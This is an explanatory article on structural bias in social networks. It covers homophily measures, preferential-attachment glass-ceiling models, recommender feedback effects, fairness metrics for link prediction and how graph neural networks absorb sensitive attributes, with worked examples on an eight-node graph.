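# Structural bias in social networks and how graph rewiring is used to reduce it

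## Networks, sensitive groups and learning from graphs

A social network is a set of people and the ties between them, such as friendships, follows and professional contacts. People form ties with others like themselves more often than chance alone would produce, so the ties usually also show, more or less clearly, who shares a gender, an ethnicity or a religion. Structural bias is a difference between such groups in how their members are placed or connected. For example, one group may have fewer ties or be further from the people who pass on news. Graph rewiring means deleting, adding or reweighting a network's links, though some authors use the term only for swapping links. Computer scientists have proposed it both to weaken structural bias and to keep that bias out of the predictions that software makes from the network.

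Most people encounter such software through friend recommenders. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the one at VK, a Russian social network with a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion links. For each user, it scores a list of candidate friends using gender, age, number of friends, a learned code for each user and, most of all, the pattern of friendships around the two people. In a live test, it raised friend additions from recommendations by 16% over VK's existing system. Such suggestions change who knows whom, so at this scale even a slight tilt towards same-gender suggestions would affect many friendships.

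*On Dyadic Fairness*, an ICLR Blog Track commentary on a research paper of the same name, illustrates how structural bias can affect one person. David responds to an ad for a software engineering job. The site then shows the ad to the people its algorithm predicts to be David's contacts, on the assumption that they resemble him. If the algorithm predicts a link between David and Adam but none between David and Sophia, Adam sees the job and Sophia does not. This is a simple case of unfair information flow, in which a person's gender or ethnicity affects whether valuable news reaches them through real or predicted links. It can happen without anyone rejecting Sophia, and she can't easily complain because she never saw the ad.

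Researchers have found this pattern in ordinary recommenders. Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, detected bias in friend recommendations on two real datasets when they used node2vec, a popular method that turns each person's position in a network into a list of numbers. Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, reported a Columbia University study of 550,000 Instagram users. Men in the data were 1.2 times more likely to like or comment on men's photos than on women's, and women favoured other women by a factor of 1.1. The Columbia team then ran two common friend-of-friend algorithms over the data. Although the starting preferences were mild, by Martineau's account the figure for women with at least ten connections fell substantially, from 48% in the original data to 36% with one algorithm and 30% with the other. The data date from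 2014, so the percentages do not describe any current platform.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports simulations that support the same conclusion. The simulations applied five link recommenders to artificial networks with a majority and a minority, where members preferred to link within their own group. Four of the five recommenders reduced the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. Visibility here means a place in the top tenth by PageRank, a score that rises when important nodes link to a node.

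### Graphs, groups and homophily

A graph represents a network as a set of nodes (here, people) and a set of links between pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is a table with one row and one column per node. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ share a link and 0 if they don't. In a weighted graph the entry can be any non-negative number, and a larger number means a stronger tie. Friendship is mutual, so $A_{uv} = A_{vu}$.

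Each node $v$ also has features, which are numbers describing the person, and a sensitive attribute $S(v)$, a property that outcomes should not depend on. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) counts as sensitive both attributes the law protects, such as race and gender, and those users may prefer to keep private, such as age and occupation. A link between $u$ and $v$ is a within-group link if $S(u) = S(v)$ and a cross-group link otherwise. This notation assumes that someone has recorded the attribute and that its categories are fixed. The ICLR Blog Track reasonably objects that gender and ethnicity often fit neither assumption.

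Homophily is the tendency of people who share an attribute to be connected more often than chance predicts, whether because they prefer each other's company or because they meet in the same places. The simplest measure of it is the share of links that stay within a group, which Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023) call the homophily ratio in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*. This ratio doesn't account for group sizes. If 90% of people belong to one group, the rest belong to another, and ties form entirely at random, 82% of links will fall within groups, and the network will look segregated when it isn't.

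The assortativity coefficient, which comes from Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, removes the part that chance explains:

$$r = \frac{W - R}{1 - R}, \qquad W = \sum_i e_{ii}, \qquad R = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

Here $W$ is the share of links that stay within a group, and $R$ is the share expected to do so under random mixing. The term $e_{ij}$ is the fraction of links that join group $i$ to group $j$. If links have no direction, half of each cross-group link counts towards $e_{ij}$ and half towards $e_{ji}$. The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the fractions of link ends that belong to group $i$, and they are equal for friendships. The numerator is therefore the excess of within-group links over random mixing, and the denominator is the largest possible excess.

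The coefficient is 1 when every link stays within a group, 0 when links ignore the groups, and negative when people favour the other group. (Chen and colleagues mistakenly describe 0 as the case where every link crosses between groups, but the formula gives a negative number in that case.) Newman applies the formula to a 1992 survey of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco. About 74% of the couples came from the same racial or ethnic group, compared with 31% under random pairing, which gives $r = 0.62$.

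### The eight-node graph

Readers can check such quantities by hand on a small graph. The following one comes from an appendix to *On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the blog post above. It has two groups of four people and one feature per person.

| Node | Group | Feature | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 1, 7 |
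| 4 | A | 8 | 1, 6 |
| 5 | B | −12 | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| 6 | B | −8 | 4, 5 |
| 7 | B | −10 | 3, 5 |
| 8 | B | −10 | 5 |

There are nine links. Six stay within a group (1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 5-6, 5-7, 5-8) and three cross (1-5, 3-7, 4-6). Three of the nine lie inside A and three inside B, so $e_{AA} = e_{BB} = 1/3$. Each group has nine of the eighteen link ends, so random mixing would put half of the links within groups. Hence

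$$r = \frac{2/3 - 1/2}{1 - 1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The divide also shows in the share of possible links that exist. Of the 12 within-group pairs, 6 are linked (50%), compared with 3 of the 16 cross-group pairs (19%), so a within-group pair is about 2.7 times as likely to be linked. Li and colleagues report this ratio for real networks. Same-gender pairs are 1.73 times as likely to be linked as mixed pairs in Oklahoma97, a school friendship network of 3,111 people, and 1.19 times as likely in UNC28, a similar network of 4,018 people. The toy graph therefore exaggerates the divide compared with these networks, at least for gender.

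### How a model learns from a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's own features, and then repeatedly combines it with the representations of the node's neighbours. The combining step has the name message passing. In its plainest form it is an average in which the node also counts itself:

$$h'_v = \frac{1}{|N(v)| + 1}\left(h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\right)$$

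where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ and $h_v$ is its current representation. A person with feature 3 and two friends with features 6 and 9 ends the round with 6. If links have weights, the average becomes a weighted one, so changing an entry of the adjacency matrix changes how much one person's features count in another's representation. A full GNN layer then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. After two layers a node's representation contains information from friends of friends.

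Some models take a plain average over a node's neighbours, while others, such as VK's system, learn how much attention to give each neighbour. All of them use the neighbourhood, which in a homophilic network carries information about the sensitive attribute even if that attribute is not an input feature.

One useful number here is the representation gap, the distance between the average representations of two groups:

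$$\lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_2, \qquad \mu_k = \text{the mean of } h_v \text{ over group } k$$

In the eight-node graph, group A has a mean feature value of 10 and group B has a mean of −10, so the gap starts at 20. One round of averaging narrows the gap but does not close it.

Two tasks account for most of the research. In node classification, the model predicts a label for each person, such as whether a job ad suits them. In link prediction, it scores how likely each pair of unlinked people is to be linked, typically by multiplying their two representations entry by entry, adding up the products and converting the sum to a probability. To test a link predictor, researchers usually hide some of the true links, train on the rest and compare the hidden links' scores with those of pairs that have no link. VK's task is slightly different because its model predicts whether a user who sees a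 suggestion will act on it.

### Measuring unequal predictions

Take node classification first, with two groups and a yes-or-no prediction $\hat Y$. The demographic parity gap is

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1)\right|$$

If a model selects 50% of men and 30% of women to see a job ad, the gap is 0.2. With more than two groups, *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) uses the largest gap between any two of them.

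Demographic parity ignores whether the people selected were suitable. The equal opportunity gap looks only at those whose true label $Y$ is positive:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|t_0 - t_1\right|, \qquad t_s = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, S = s)$$

In words: among people who really do qualify, how much more often does the model pick those from one group?

In link prediction the unit is a pair of people, so the comparison runs between kinds of pair. Dyadic fairness (a dyad is a pair) is the requirement that predicted links do not depend on whether the two people share the sensitive attribute. Li and colleagues write it as

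$$\Pr(g(u,v) \mid S(u) = S(v)) = \Pr(g(u,v) \mid S(u) \neq S(v))$$

where $g(u,v)$ is the score. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the demographic parity gap for pairs, with $f(u,v)$ as the predicted probability of a link:

$$\Delta_{DP}^{link} = \left|E[f(u,v) \mid S(u) = S(v)] - E[f(u,v) \mid S(u) \neq S(v)]\right|$$

The dyadic fairness gap is the difference between the average prediction for within-group pairs and for cross-group pairs. Kariotakis and Konar compute it from scores rather than yes-or-no decisions because a recommender ranks candidates and has no natural cut-off. Dyadic fairness requires the whole distribution of scores to match, but the gap compares only averages, so a gap of zero is necessary but not sufficient. Some researchers compare every combination of groups separately (women with women, men with men, women with men), and Mattos, Lina and Silva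 (2025) argue in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that pooling the combinations hides differences between subgroups.

The equal opportunity gap carries over to pairs if the averages include true links only:

$$\Delta_{EO}^{link} = \left|E[f(u,v) \mid S(u) = S(v),\, A_{uv} = 1] - E[f(u,v) \mid S(u) \neq S(v),\, A_{uv} = 1]\right|$$

A large value means that the model recognises real friendships within groups better than real friendships across them, or the reverse.

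Accuracy needs its own measure, and in link prediction that is usually AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen non-link:

$$AUC = P(g_{link} > g_{non\text{-}link}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(g_{link} = g_{non\text{-}link})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The measures conflict, as three artificial predictors on the eight-node graph show. The first gives 1 to each of the nine links and 0 to the other 19 pairs. The second gives 1 to every within-group pair and 0 to every cross-group pair. The third gives every pair 0.5.

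| Predictor | AUC | Parity gap for pairs | Equal opportunity gap for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the network | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Group membership only | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same score for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor that uses only group membership beats guessing by a fair margin. Group membership helps prediction in a homophilic network, so a model will pick up the sensitive attribute without being instructed to. The exact copy has no equal opportunity gap but reproduces the full divide between the groups. This is because equal opportunity is measured against the recorded links as ground truth, which in a friendship network already contain the homophily.

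The constant predictor gets zero on both fairness measures but is useless. ICLR Blog Track points to a general result behind this. If one kind of pair has links more often than the other, only degenerate predictors can satisfy parity and also treat both kinds of pair alike among true links and among non-links.

### Editing the data and editing the network

"Rewiring" can mean changing the social network itself or editing the copy of the graph from which a model learns. If someone deletes the link 1-3 from that copy, the model stops averaging the features of nodes 1 and 3 directly, but the two people remain friends and still hear each other's news. Li and colleagues edit the copy. Their method adjusts the weights of existing links and never creates new ones, because they fear that fictitious links would misdirect message passing. Kariotakis and Konar likewise use "rewire" for methods that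 change the link structure before training.

A platform can also change the real network by introducing people to each other. If it introduces person 2 to person 8 and they become friends, the network gains a tenth link, and a job ad that starts with person 8 can reach person 2 in one step instead of three. The new friendship lowers the real network's assortativity to 0.20. Deleting the link 1-3 from the training copy lowers that copy's assortativity by a similar amount, from 0.33 to 0.24, but does not change what anyone hears.

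Edited training data can still affect the real network indirectly, because a recommender trained on it will make different suggestions and users will accept some of them. The effect may also change over time. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) argues that link predictors learn to reproduce the ties they observe, and so favour within-group pairs in a homophilic network. It also argues that an algorithm can meet a parity target at the start and still amplify bias as the network evolves. A small parity gap on stored data is therefore evidence about a model's scores, but whether Sophia sees the job ad also depends on which suggestions the platform displays and who accepts them.

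## How ties form and why one group can end up worse placed

A friend recommender learns from ties that people formed mostly without using it. The bias in those ties began with whom people could meet, whom they liked and whom they kept as friends, and different combinations of these factors can produce the same pattern in the data.

### Where homophily comes from

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, a review of several decades of sociology, split homophily into two parts. Baseline homophily is the amount that would arise if people picked their contacts at random from those available. Inbreeding homophily is everything above that. It includes the effects of preference, but also those of segregated schools and clubs, and of correlated attributes, as when ethnicity is tied to income and income decides the neighbourhood. The assortativity coefficient subtracts the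 baseline for the network as a whole, so it has the same limitation, and a high value may reflect people's preferences or where they spend their time.

Group size alone can make people's social circles very different. Suppose 20 people in a village of 100 belong to a minority, and everyone has ten friends picked at random. A minority member then has about eight majority friends, while a majority member has about two minority friends. Majority members mostly see each other, even though nobody has shown any preference. McPherson and colleagues report this pattern from American surveys, where white people had the most uniform networks and the smallest ethnic groups had networks full of majority members. Small groups also counteract this effect by forming ties among themselves. About 80% of Jewish marriages joined two Jewish people, although Jewish people made up less than 2% of the population.

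Gender is a useful contrast because men and women are about equally numerous, so workplaces and clubs can separate them but population size cannot. In the data that McPherson and colleagues review, joining a voluntary association brought the average man 37 fellow members, of whom eight were women, and the average woman 29, of whom four were men. Someone who chose friends from such a club without regard to gender would still end up with mostly same-gender friends.

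Psychology experiments have shown that people also like those they think are similar to them. But studies that directly compared preference with the settings in which people meet have routinely found that the settings matter a great deal. Preference may have more influence on which ties last. Schoolchildren dropped cross-sex and cross-race friendships more often than others, so one can't tell from a snapshot of a network whether a missing tie never formed or formed and ended.

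Triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a friend in common to become friends, builds on existing homophily. In the eight-node graph, 19 pairs have no link. Of these, all six within-group pairs share a friend, but only six of the 13 cross-group pairs do. If people met only through friends, half of their introductions would be within a group, compared with 32% (6 of 19) if they met at random.

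Whether closure divides the network further depends on which introductions people accept. If they accept all twelve, the within-group share of links falls from 67% to 57%. If they accept every within-group introduction and half of the cross-group ones, the share stays at 67%. Closure deepens the divide only if their preference for within-group introductions is stronger than that. Closure in real networks seems to be selective. A child who is not friends with a friend's friend can befriend that child or drop the mutual friend, and in the school studies children were more likely to drop a cross-sex friendship than to add another.

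### Chances to meet and chances to befriend

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, measured how much of the social divide between richer and poorer people comes from unequal chances to meet. They studied 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, about 82% of the population of that age, and traced friendships to the high school, college, workplace, religious group, recreational group or neighbourhood where they began. "Richer" and "poorer" here mean the upper and lower halves of the users when ranked on an index that combines measures such as neighbourhood income and education.

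Let $s$ be the share of richer people in a group such as a school, and $q$ the share of richer people among the friends that someone makes there. Then

$$\text{exposure} = 2s, \qquad \text{friending bias} = 1 - \frac{q}{s}, \qquad \text{connectedness} = 2q$$

Connectedness is exposure multiplied by one minus friending bias. For example, if 40% of a school's pupils are richer and they make up 30% of a poorer pupil's friends there, exposure is 0.8, friending bias is 0.25 and connectedness is 0.6.

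The average poorer person had a connectedness of 0.83 and the average richer person 1.53. Chetty and colleagues estimated how much of this gap would close if the poorer person had the richer person's circumstances, changing one factor at a time. Making friends in the same mix of settings (more in college, fewer in the neighbourhood) would close 12%. Also belonging to groups with as many richer members would bring the total to 54%. Friending bias accounted for the remaining 46%, so perfectly integrated schools and neighbourhoods would still leave nearly half of the gap. The shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps, because the factors multiply.

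Chetty and colleagues use "friending bias" as a statistical term that doesn't imply snobbery, and their data suggest that it depends on the setting at least as much as on the people. For poorer people the bias averaged 0.17 in neighbourhoods and −0.03 in religious groups. The same members of religious groups showed much more bias everywhere else, so the difference can't be due to religious groups attracting unusually open people. Two large Chicago-area high schools, Walter Payton and Evanston Township, have similar shares of richer families, but Evanston has much higher friending bias. One possible reason is that Evanston's pupils differ more in academic preparation and so sit in different classes. If so, its friending bias partly reflects a lack of exposure between richer and poorer pupils in class.

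The split is different when ZIP codes are compared. Exposure explained 73% of the difference between the ZIP codes with the most and the least connected poorer residents, while friending bias explained only 16%. Introducing neighbours to each other would therefore do little in a place where few richer people live.

Richer friends matter because they can pass on advantages. Across ZIP codes, 10% higher connectedness to richer people was associated with a 2.4% higher adult income rank for children from poorer families. This is a correlation, though counties' estimated causal effects on mobility were also correlated with both exposure to richer people and friending bias.

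### When newcomers follow the crowd

Homophily alone does not favour either group. If two groups are the same size and their members behave identically, swapping the group names changes nothing, so on average both end up with the same number of ties. One group falls behind only if the groups differ in size, existing ties, the rate at which members arrive, the strength of their homophily or, as with income, what their members have to offer.

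Preferential attachment can enlarge such a difference. A person's degree is their number of ties, and under preferential attachment a newcomer picks person $i$ with probability proportional to degree:

$$P(i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_l k_l}$$

In the eight-node graph, node 1 has four of the 18 link ends, so a newcomer would pick it 22% of the time. Node 2 has one, so a newcomer would pick it 6% of the time. This can happen without anyone counting ties, because a newcomer who meets a random person and then befriends one of that person's friends will tend to befriend someone popular.

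Avin, Mathieu and colleagues, in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* (2015), combined this rule with homophily and a minority. Their network grows by one person and one tie at a time:

1. A newcomer arrives, who belongs to the minority with probability $r$, where $r$ is below one half.
2. The newcomer picks an existing person by preferential attachment.
3. If the two belong to the same group, they form a tie. If not, they form one with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the newcomer picks again until a tie forms.

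With $\rho = 1$ there is no homophily, and with $\rho = 0$ no newcomer links to the other group. The rule is the same for both groups, and every newcomer gets a tie. Avin and colleagues explain the harm with the example of students choosing mentors. If professors lose the same fraction of applicants of the opposite sex, a male professor loses little, because most applicants are men, but a female professor ends up with noticeably fewer students. Later students then pass her over because she has few.

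Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of all link ends. It settles at the value that new arrivals leave unchanged:

$$2\alpha = r + r\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \rho(1-\alpha)} + (1-r)\,\frac{\rho\alpha}{\rho\alpha + 1 - \alpha}$$

The left side is the expected number of minority ends on each new link. On the right, $r$ is the contribution from the newcomer's own end, the middle term is the contribution from minority newcomers who link to minority members, and the last term is the contribution from majority newcomers who do so. For a minority of 30% and $\rho = 0.7$, the solution is $\alpha \approx 0.277$. Minority members then average 1.85 ties and majority members 2.07, a fairly small difference.

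The gap is wider among people with more ties. In both groups the number of people with $k$ ties falls roughly as $k^{-\beta}$, but $\beta$ is larger for the minority, about 3.18 against 2.94 in this example. Among people with at least $k$ ties, the ratio of minority to majority members therefore drops by a factor of about 1.7 whenever $k$ rises tenfold. Avin and colleagues define a glass ceiling as this ratio going to zero, and they prove that this happens in a network that grows forever, for any minority below one half and any $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1. In a network where the best-connected person has a few hundred ties, the model with these settings makes minority members scarcer at the top but comes nowhere near excluding them.

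They also prove that no glass ceiling appears when the groups are equal in size, when there is no homophily, or when homophily is complete, because popularity then grows separately within each group. A stricter form of the effect, which compares the average squared degree of the two groups, does not arise if newcomers pick people uniformly instead of by degree. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) uses a different model and reaches the related conclusion that homophily creates a glass ceiling only if it acts on the step where newcomers favour popular people.

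For evidence, Avin and colleagues used over 30 years of publication records to build a network of mentors and students in computer science, with 434,232 researchers. Women made up 21% of them but less than 15% of those with at least two ties, and their share kept falling at higher degrees. The network also shows how easily a difference in degree can be mistaken for homophily. Based only on the numbers of men and women, random mixing would produce about 128,000 mixed-gender ties. The data contain 101,607, which is 21% fewer. But women had fewer ties on average (1.48, against 1.87 for men), and accounting for this lowers the expected number to about 110,800 and the shortfall to 8%. The records fit the model but don't prove that it is the cause. As Avin and colleagues acknowledge, women leaving research earlier than men could produce a similar pattern.

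### More homophily is not always worse for a minority

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, extended the model to groups that prefer each other. A newcomer $j$ links to person $i$ with probability

$$\Pi_i = \frac{h_{ij}k_i}{\sum_l h_{lj}k_l}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is $h$ if the two belong to the same group and $1-h$ if they don't. At $h = 0.5$ groups are irrelevant, at 1 everyone links within the group, and at 0 everyone links across. From 0.5 upwards this is Avin and colleagues' rule in another notation, with $\rho = (1-h)/h$. For a minority of 20%, the equations of Karimi and colleagues have these solutions:

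| $h$ | Minority's share of link ends | Exponent, minority | Exponent, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | 17.3% | 3.38 | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 16.2% | 3.61 | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | 17.5% | 3.34 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A larger exponent means fewer people with very many ties. When everyone prefers the other group, the minority does extremely well, because four fifths of newcomers seek ties with one fifth of the people. Moderate homophily is worst for the minority, and Karimi and colleagues put the low point near 0.8. At that level, most majority newcomers no longer form ties with the minority, while some minority newcomers still choose popular majority members. At higher levels, ties within the minority make up for the loss.

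But those recovered ties do not restore access to the other group. Karimi and colleagues also simulated a piece of news that starts with a random person and passes along each tie with a fixed probability. The time it took to travel between the groups rose steeply from about $h = 0.9$. At $h = 1$ the news never crossed, even though the two groups look equal by degree.

Real data fit this pattern reasonably well. In an online dating network, where most contacts were between men and women, the smaller group was over-represented among the best connected. Physics papers in a citation network were strongly homophilic by subfield, and the smaller subfield was heavily under-represented at the top. In a network of 280,200 computer science co-authors, homophily was mild ($h$ around 0.57), and women were only mildly under-represented at the top. The effect was much larger in the mentor network, which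 comes from the same publication database, so the size of the effect depends on the kind of tie.

All of this assumes that both groups are equally homophilic. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* drops that assumption in simulated networks of one-way links, such as follows. When both groups are homophilic, a minority can get its fair share of PageRank only if it is the more homophilic of the two. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that a more homophilic minority can outgrow the majority if the difference in homophily is large or the groups are close in size. *Stronger together* (2024) derives a threshold of 25% of the network, below which a minority that favours links within the group loses visibility. The models differ in their details, but favouring such links is plainly a less reliable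 strategy for a group of 10% than for a group of 45%.

### What recommenders add

Link recommenders also help ties form, and most draw on the forces just described. They suggest friends of friends, who often have many ties. Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018) worked out the effects of these suggestions in *Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks*, the Columbia study of Instagram.

The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) describes a model of how ties form with and without a recommender. Without one, a newcomer either picks a random person or copies one of a random person's links, and accepts a choice from the other group only with probability $\rho$. With a recommender, some newcomers start from a random person, walk two steps along existing ties, and apply the same acceptance rule to the person they reach. In both cases, the minority's share of ties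 settles below its share of the population, and it settles lower with the recommender. The recommender would not create bias in a network that had none.

Their Instagram data predate the platform's suggested accounts, so the drop in women's share under the two algorithms describes hypothetical suggestions, not ties that users formed. Women lost share even though they made up 54% of the users. Horta Ribeiro (2022) attributes this to unequal homophily, since men favoured their own gender more strongly than women did. If the two factors, 1.2 and 1.1, are used as attachment weights in the equations of Karimi and colleagues, women end up with about 53% of the ties, slightly less than their share of users. Horta Ribeiro also notes that the theorem depends on strong assumptions, including a particular random-walk recommender.

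*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of systems and let the effects build up. The study started with a sample of 500,000 users and 2.8 million one-way links from Tuenti, a former Spanish social network. Splitting the users at age 16 gave a minority of 30%. The researchers then relabelled users and swapped links to make four variants with different minority sizes and levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of the users received three suggestions, all friends of friends. Users accepted or rejected them according to one of three behaviour rules, and the recommender then retrained on the enlarged network.

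A sufficiently homophilic minority gained disproportionate exposure under every recommender, while a minority that preferred the other group lost exposure. The minority's homophily affected how fast the exposure gap grew, and the minority's size affected how large the gap became. How users decided which suggestions to accept mattered less than the starting network and the algorithm.

Karimi and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, with homophily hurting minorities and cross-group preference helping them. Differences in the starting networks explain most of the conflict. Karimi and colleagues changed both groups' preferences together. In three of the variants, Fabbri and colleagues changed only the minority's preferences and left the majority neutral, so majority members followed the minority in proportion to its size. In one variant, a minority of 10% directed half of its links to itself.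 If everyone follows the same number of people, that minority receives 14% of all links before the first recommendation. In the variant with a minority of 30% that preferred the majority, the same calculation gives 22.5%. The recommenders increased an advantage or disadvantage that the minority already had in the network.

Group size alone is therefore an unreliable guide to who will benefit, and the outcome also depends on the algorithm. In the simulations of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, personalised PageRank and two related methods reduced minority visibility when each group initially preferred ties to the other. Collaborative filtering, which suggests the contacts of people with similar contacts, reduced it when the minority was more homophilic than the majority. Fabbri and colleagues, however, found that collaborative filtering was among the algorithms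 that benefited such a minority. Both results may be right, because the studies used different starting networks and different measures: one counted places in the top tenth by PageRank, and the other measured overall exposure. A newer simulation, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), can't resolve the disagreement because it leaves out homophily, one-way ties and changes in the network over time.

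The studies agree more about individuals than about groups. Fabbri and colleagues found that after a few rounds, some recommenders sent most new links to a small set of popular people, in both the minority and the majority and at every level of homophily. In the 2026 simulations of five recommenders, all but node2vec favoured people who already had many incoming links. Node2vec looks for people whose positions in the network are close to the user's, and those people need not be popular. It is still not neutral between groups, since Rahman and colleagues detected bias in it.

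*Networked Inequality* (2023) treats preferential attachment as a separate bias in GNN link prediction. The usual fairness measure for pairs can miss this bias. A model could give within-group and cross-group pairs the same average score, for a parity gap of zero, while giving high scores only to pairs that include someone popular. If few minority members became popular as the network grew, most new ties will still go to the majority.

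## How graph neural networks turn network structure into unequal predictions

Deleting gender or ethnicity from a platform's data does little to keep its model neutral in a homophilic network, because the missing value can be inferred from a person's friends. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes how this happens through message passing. Most of a person's neighbours belong to that person's group, so each round mixes the group's features into the person's representation. The representation ends up encoding the group even though the attribute was never an input.

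### What neighbours give away

Much of the evidence comes from Pokec, a Slovak social network. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, drew two samples from it, Pokec-z with 67,797 users and Pokec-n with 66,569. The sensitive attribute is the region where a user lives, and the task is to predict the user's field of work. In Pokec-z, 95% of links join users from the same region. For a randomly chosen link, guessing one user's region from the other's is therefore right 95% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the larger region.

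In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a GNN absorbs this information. They trained two models on Pokec-z to predict users' working field, without region as an input. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses only a user's own features. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used GNN, which differed from the MLP only in its message passing. They then froze the first layer of each model and trained a simple classifier to predict users' region from that layer's output. With the MLP's output, the classifier put everyone in the larger region. With the GCN's output, it recognised many users from the smaller region, as long as their friends came from there too. So the GCN had picked up the region from users' friends, since users' own features revealed little about it.

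### One round of averaging by hand

In the eight-node graph, the features already differ by group. One round of averaging changes them as follows:

| Node | Group | Before | Average | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | (12 + 10 + 10 + 8 − 12) / 5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | A | 10 | (10 + 12) / 2 | 11 |
| 3 | A | 10 | (10 + 12 − 10) / 3 | 4 |
| 4 | A | 8 | (8 + 12 − 8) / 3 | 4 |
| 5 | B | −12 | (−12 + 12 − 8 − 10 − 10) / 5 | −5.6 |
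| 6 | B | −8 | (−8 + 8 − 12) / 3 | −4 |
| 7 | B | −10 | (−10 + 10 − 12) / 3 | −4 |
| 8 | B | −10 | (−10 − 12) / 2 | −11 |

The mean of group A falls from 10 to 6.15 and that of group B rises from −10 to −6.15, so the representation gap shrinks from 20 to 12.3, as Li and colleagues report. Nodes 2 and 8 now have the most extreme values because neither has a neighbour in the other group to move its value towards the middle. Nodes 2 and 3 both started at 10 and now differ by 7, only because their neighbours differ.

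Further rounds shrink the gap to 7.9 after two and 0.43 after ten. But after every round, all of group A is above zero and all of group B is below it. A later layer can multiply these tiny values by a large weight and recover the groups perfectly, so a small gap alone is weak reassurance.

### From representations to link scores

Li and colleagues worked out how the representation gap limits the unfairness of a link predictor. They assume that the model scores a pair with a generalised inner product,

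$$g(u,v) = h_u^\top \Sigma\, h_v$$

where $\Sigma$ is a positive-definite matrix that can stretch some directions more than others. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary inner product. Their Proposition 4.1 is

$$\left|E[g \mid S(u) = S(v)] - E[g \mid S(u) \neq S(v)]\right| \le Q\,\lVert \Sigma \rVert_2\,\lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_2$$

Here $Q$ is an upper limit on the length of any representation, and $\lVert \Sigma \rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $\Sigma$ can stretch a vector. The proof works because the average inner product between members of two groups equals the inner product of the group means. If the two means are equal, within-group and cross-group pairs get the same average score.

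After averaging, the eight-node graph has $Q = 11$ and a gap of 12.3, so the limit is about 135. The actual difference is 76 if a node can also pair with itself, as in the proposition. It was 200 before averaging.

These are raw scores, which a recommender normally converts to probabilities with a sigmoid function. In the example, every within-group product is at least 16 and every cross-group product is at most −16, so the probabilities are almost exactly 1 and 0. Averaging therefore reduces the raw difference by 62% but leaves the parity gap for pairs at 1.00. Trained models usually produce less extreme scores, but the example shows why Kariotakis and Konar bound the probability rather than the raw score. Their bound depends on the spread within each group as well as on the distance between the means. *FairWire* (2024) uses raw scores but extends the analysis to attributes with more than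 two values.

Theorem 4.1 of Li and colleagues deals with the averaging step. If $\Delta'$ is the representation gap after one round, then

$$\max\{\alpha_{\min}\lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_\infty - 2\sigma,\, 0\} \le \Delta' \le \alpha_{\max}\lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_2 + 2\sqrt{M}\,\sigma$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single coordinate, and $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$ are the smaller and larger of

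$$\alpha_1 = \left|1 - \frac{m_w}{D_{\max}}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\right|, \qquad \alpha_2 = \left|1 - \frac{b_0}{n_0} - \frac{b_1}{n_1}\right|$$

| Term | Meaning | Eight-node graph |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | How many numbers each representation contains | 1 |
| $\sigma$ | Largest deviation of any node from its group's mean, in any coordinate | 2 |
| $m_w$ | Total weight of the cross-group links | 3 |
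| $D_{\max}$ | Largest total link weight of any node, counting itself | 5 |
| $n_0, n_1$ | Group sizes | 4 and 4 |
| $b_0, b_1$ | Members with at least one cross-group neighbour | 3 and 3 |
| $\alpha_1$ | | 0.7 |
| $\alpha_2$ | | 0.5 |

The upper limit is 0.7 × 20 + 4 = 18 and the lower limit is 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6. The observed 12.3 lies between them.

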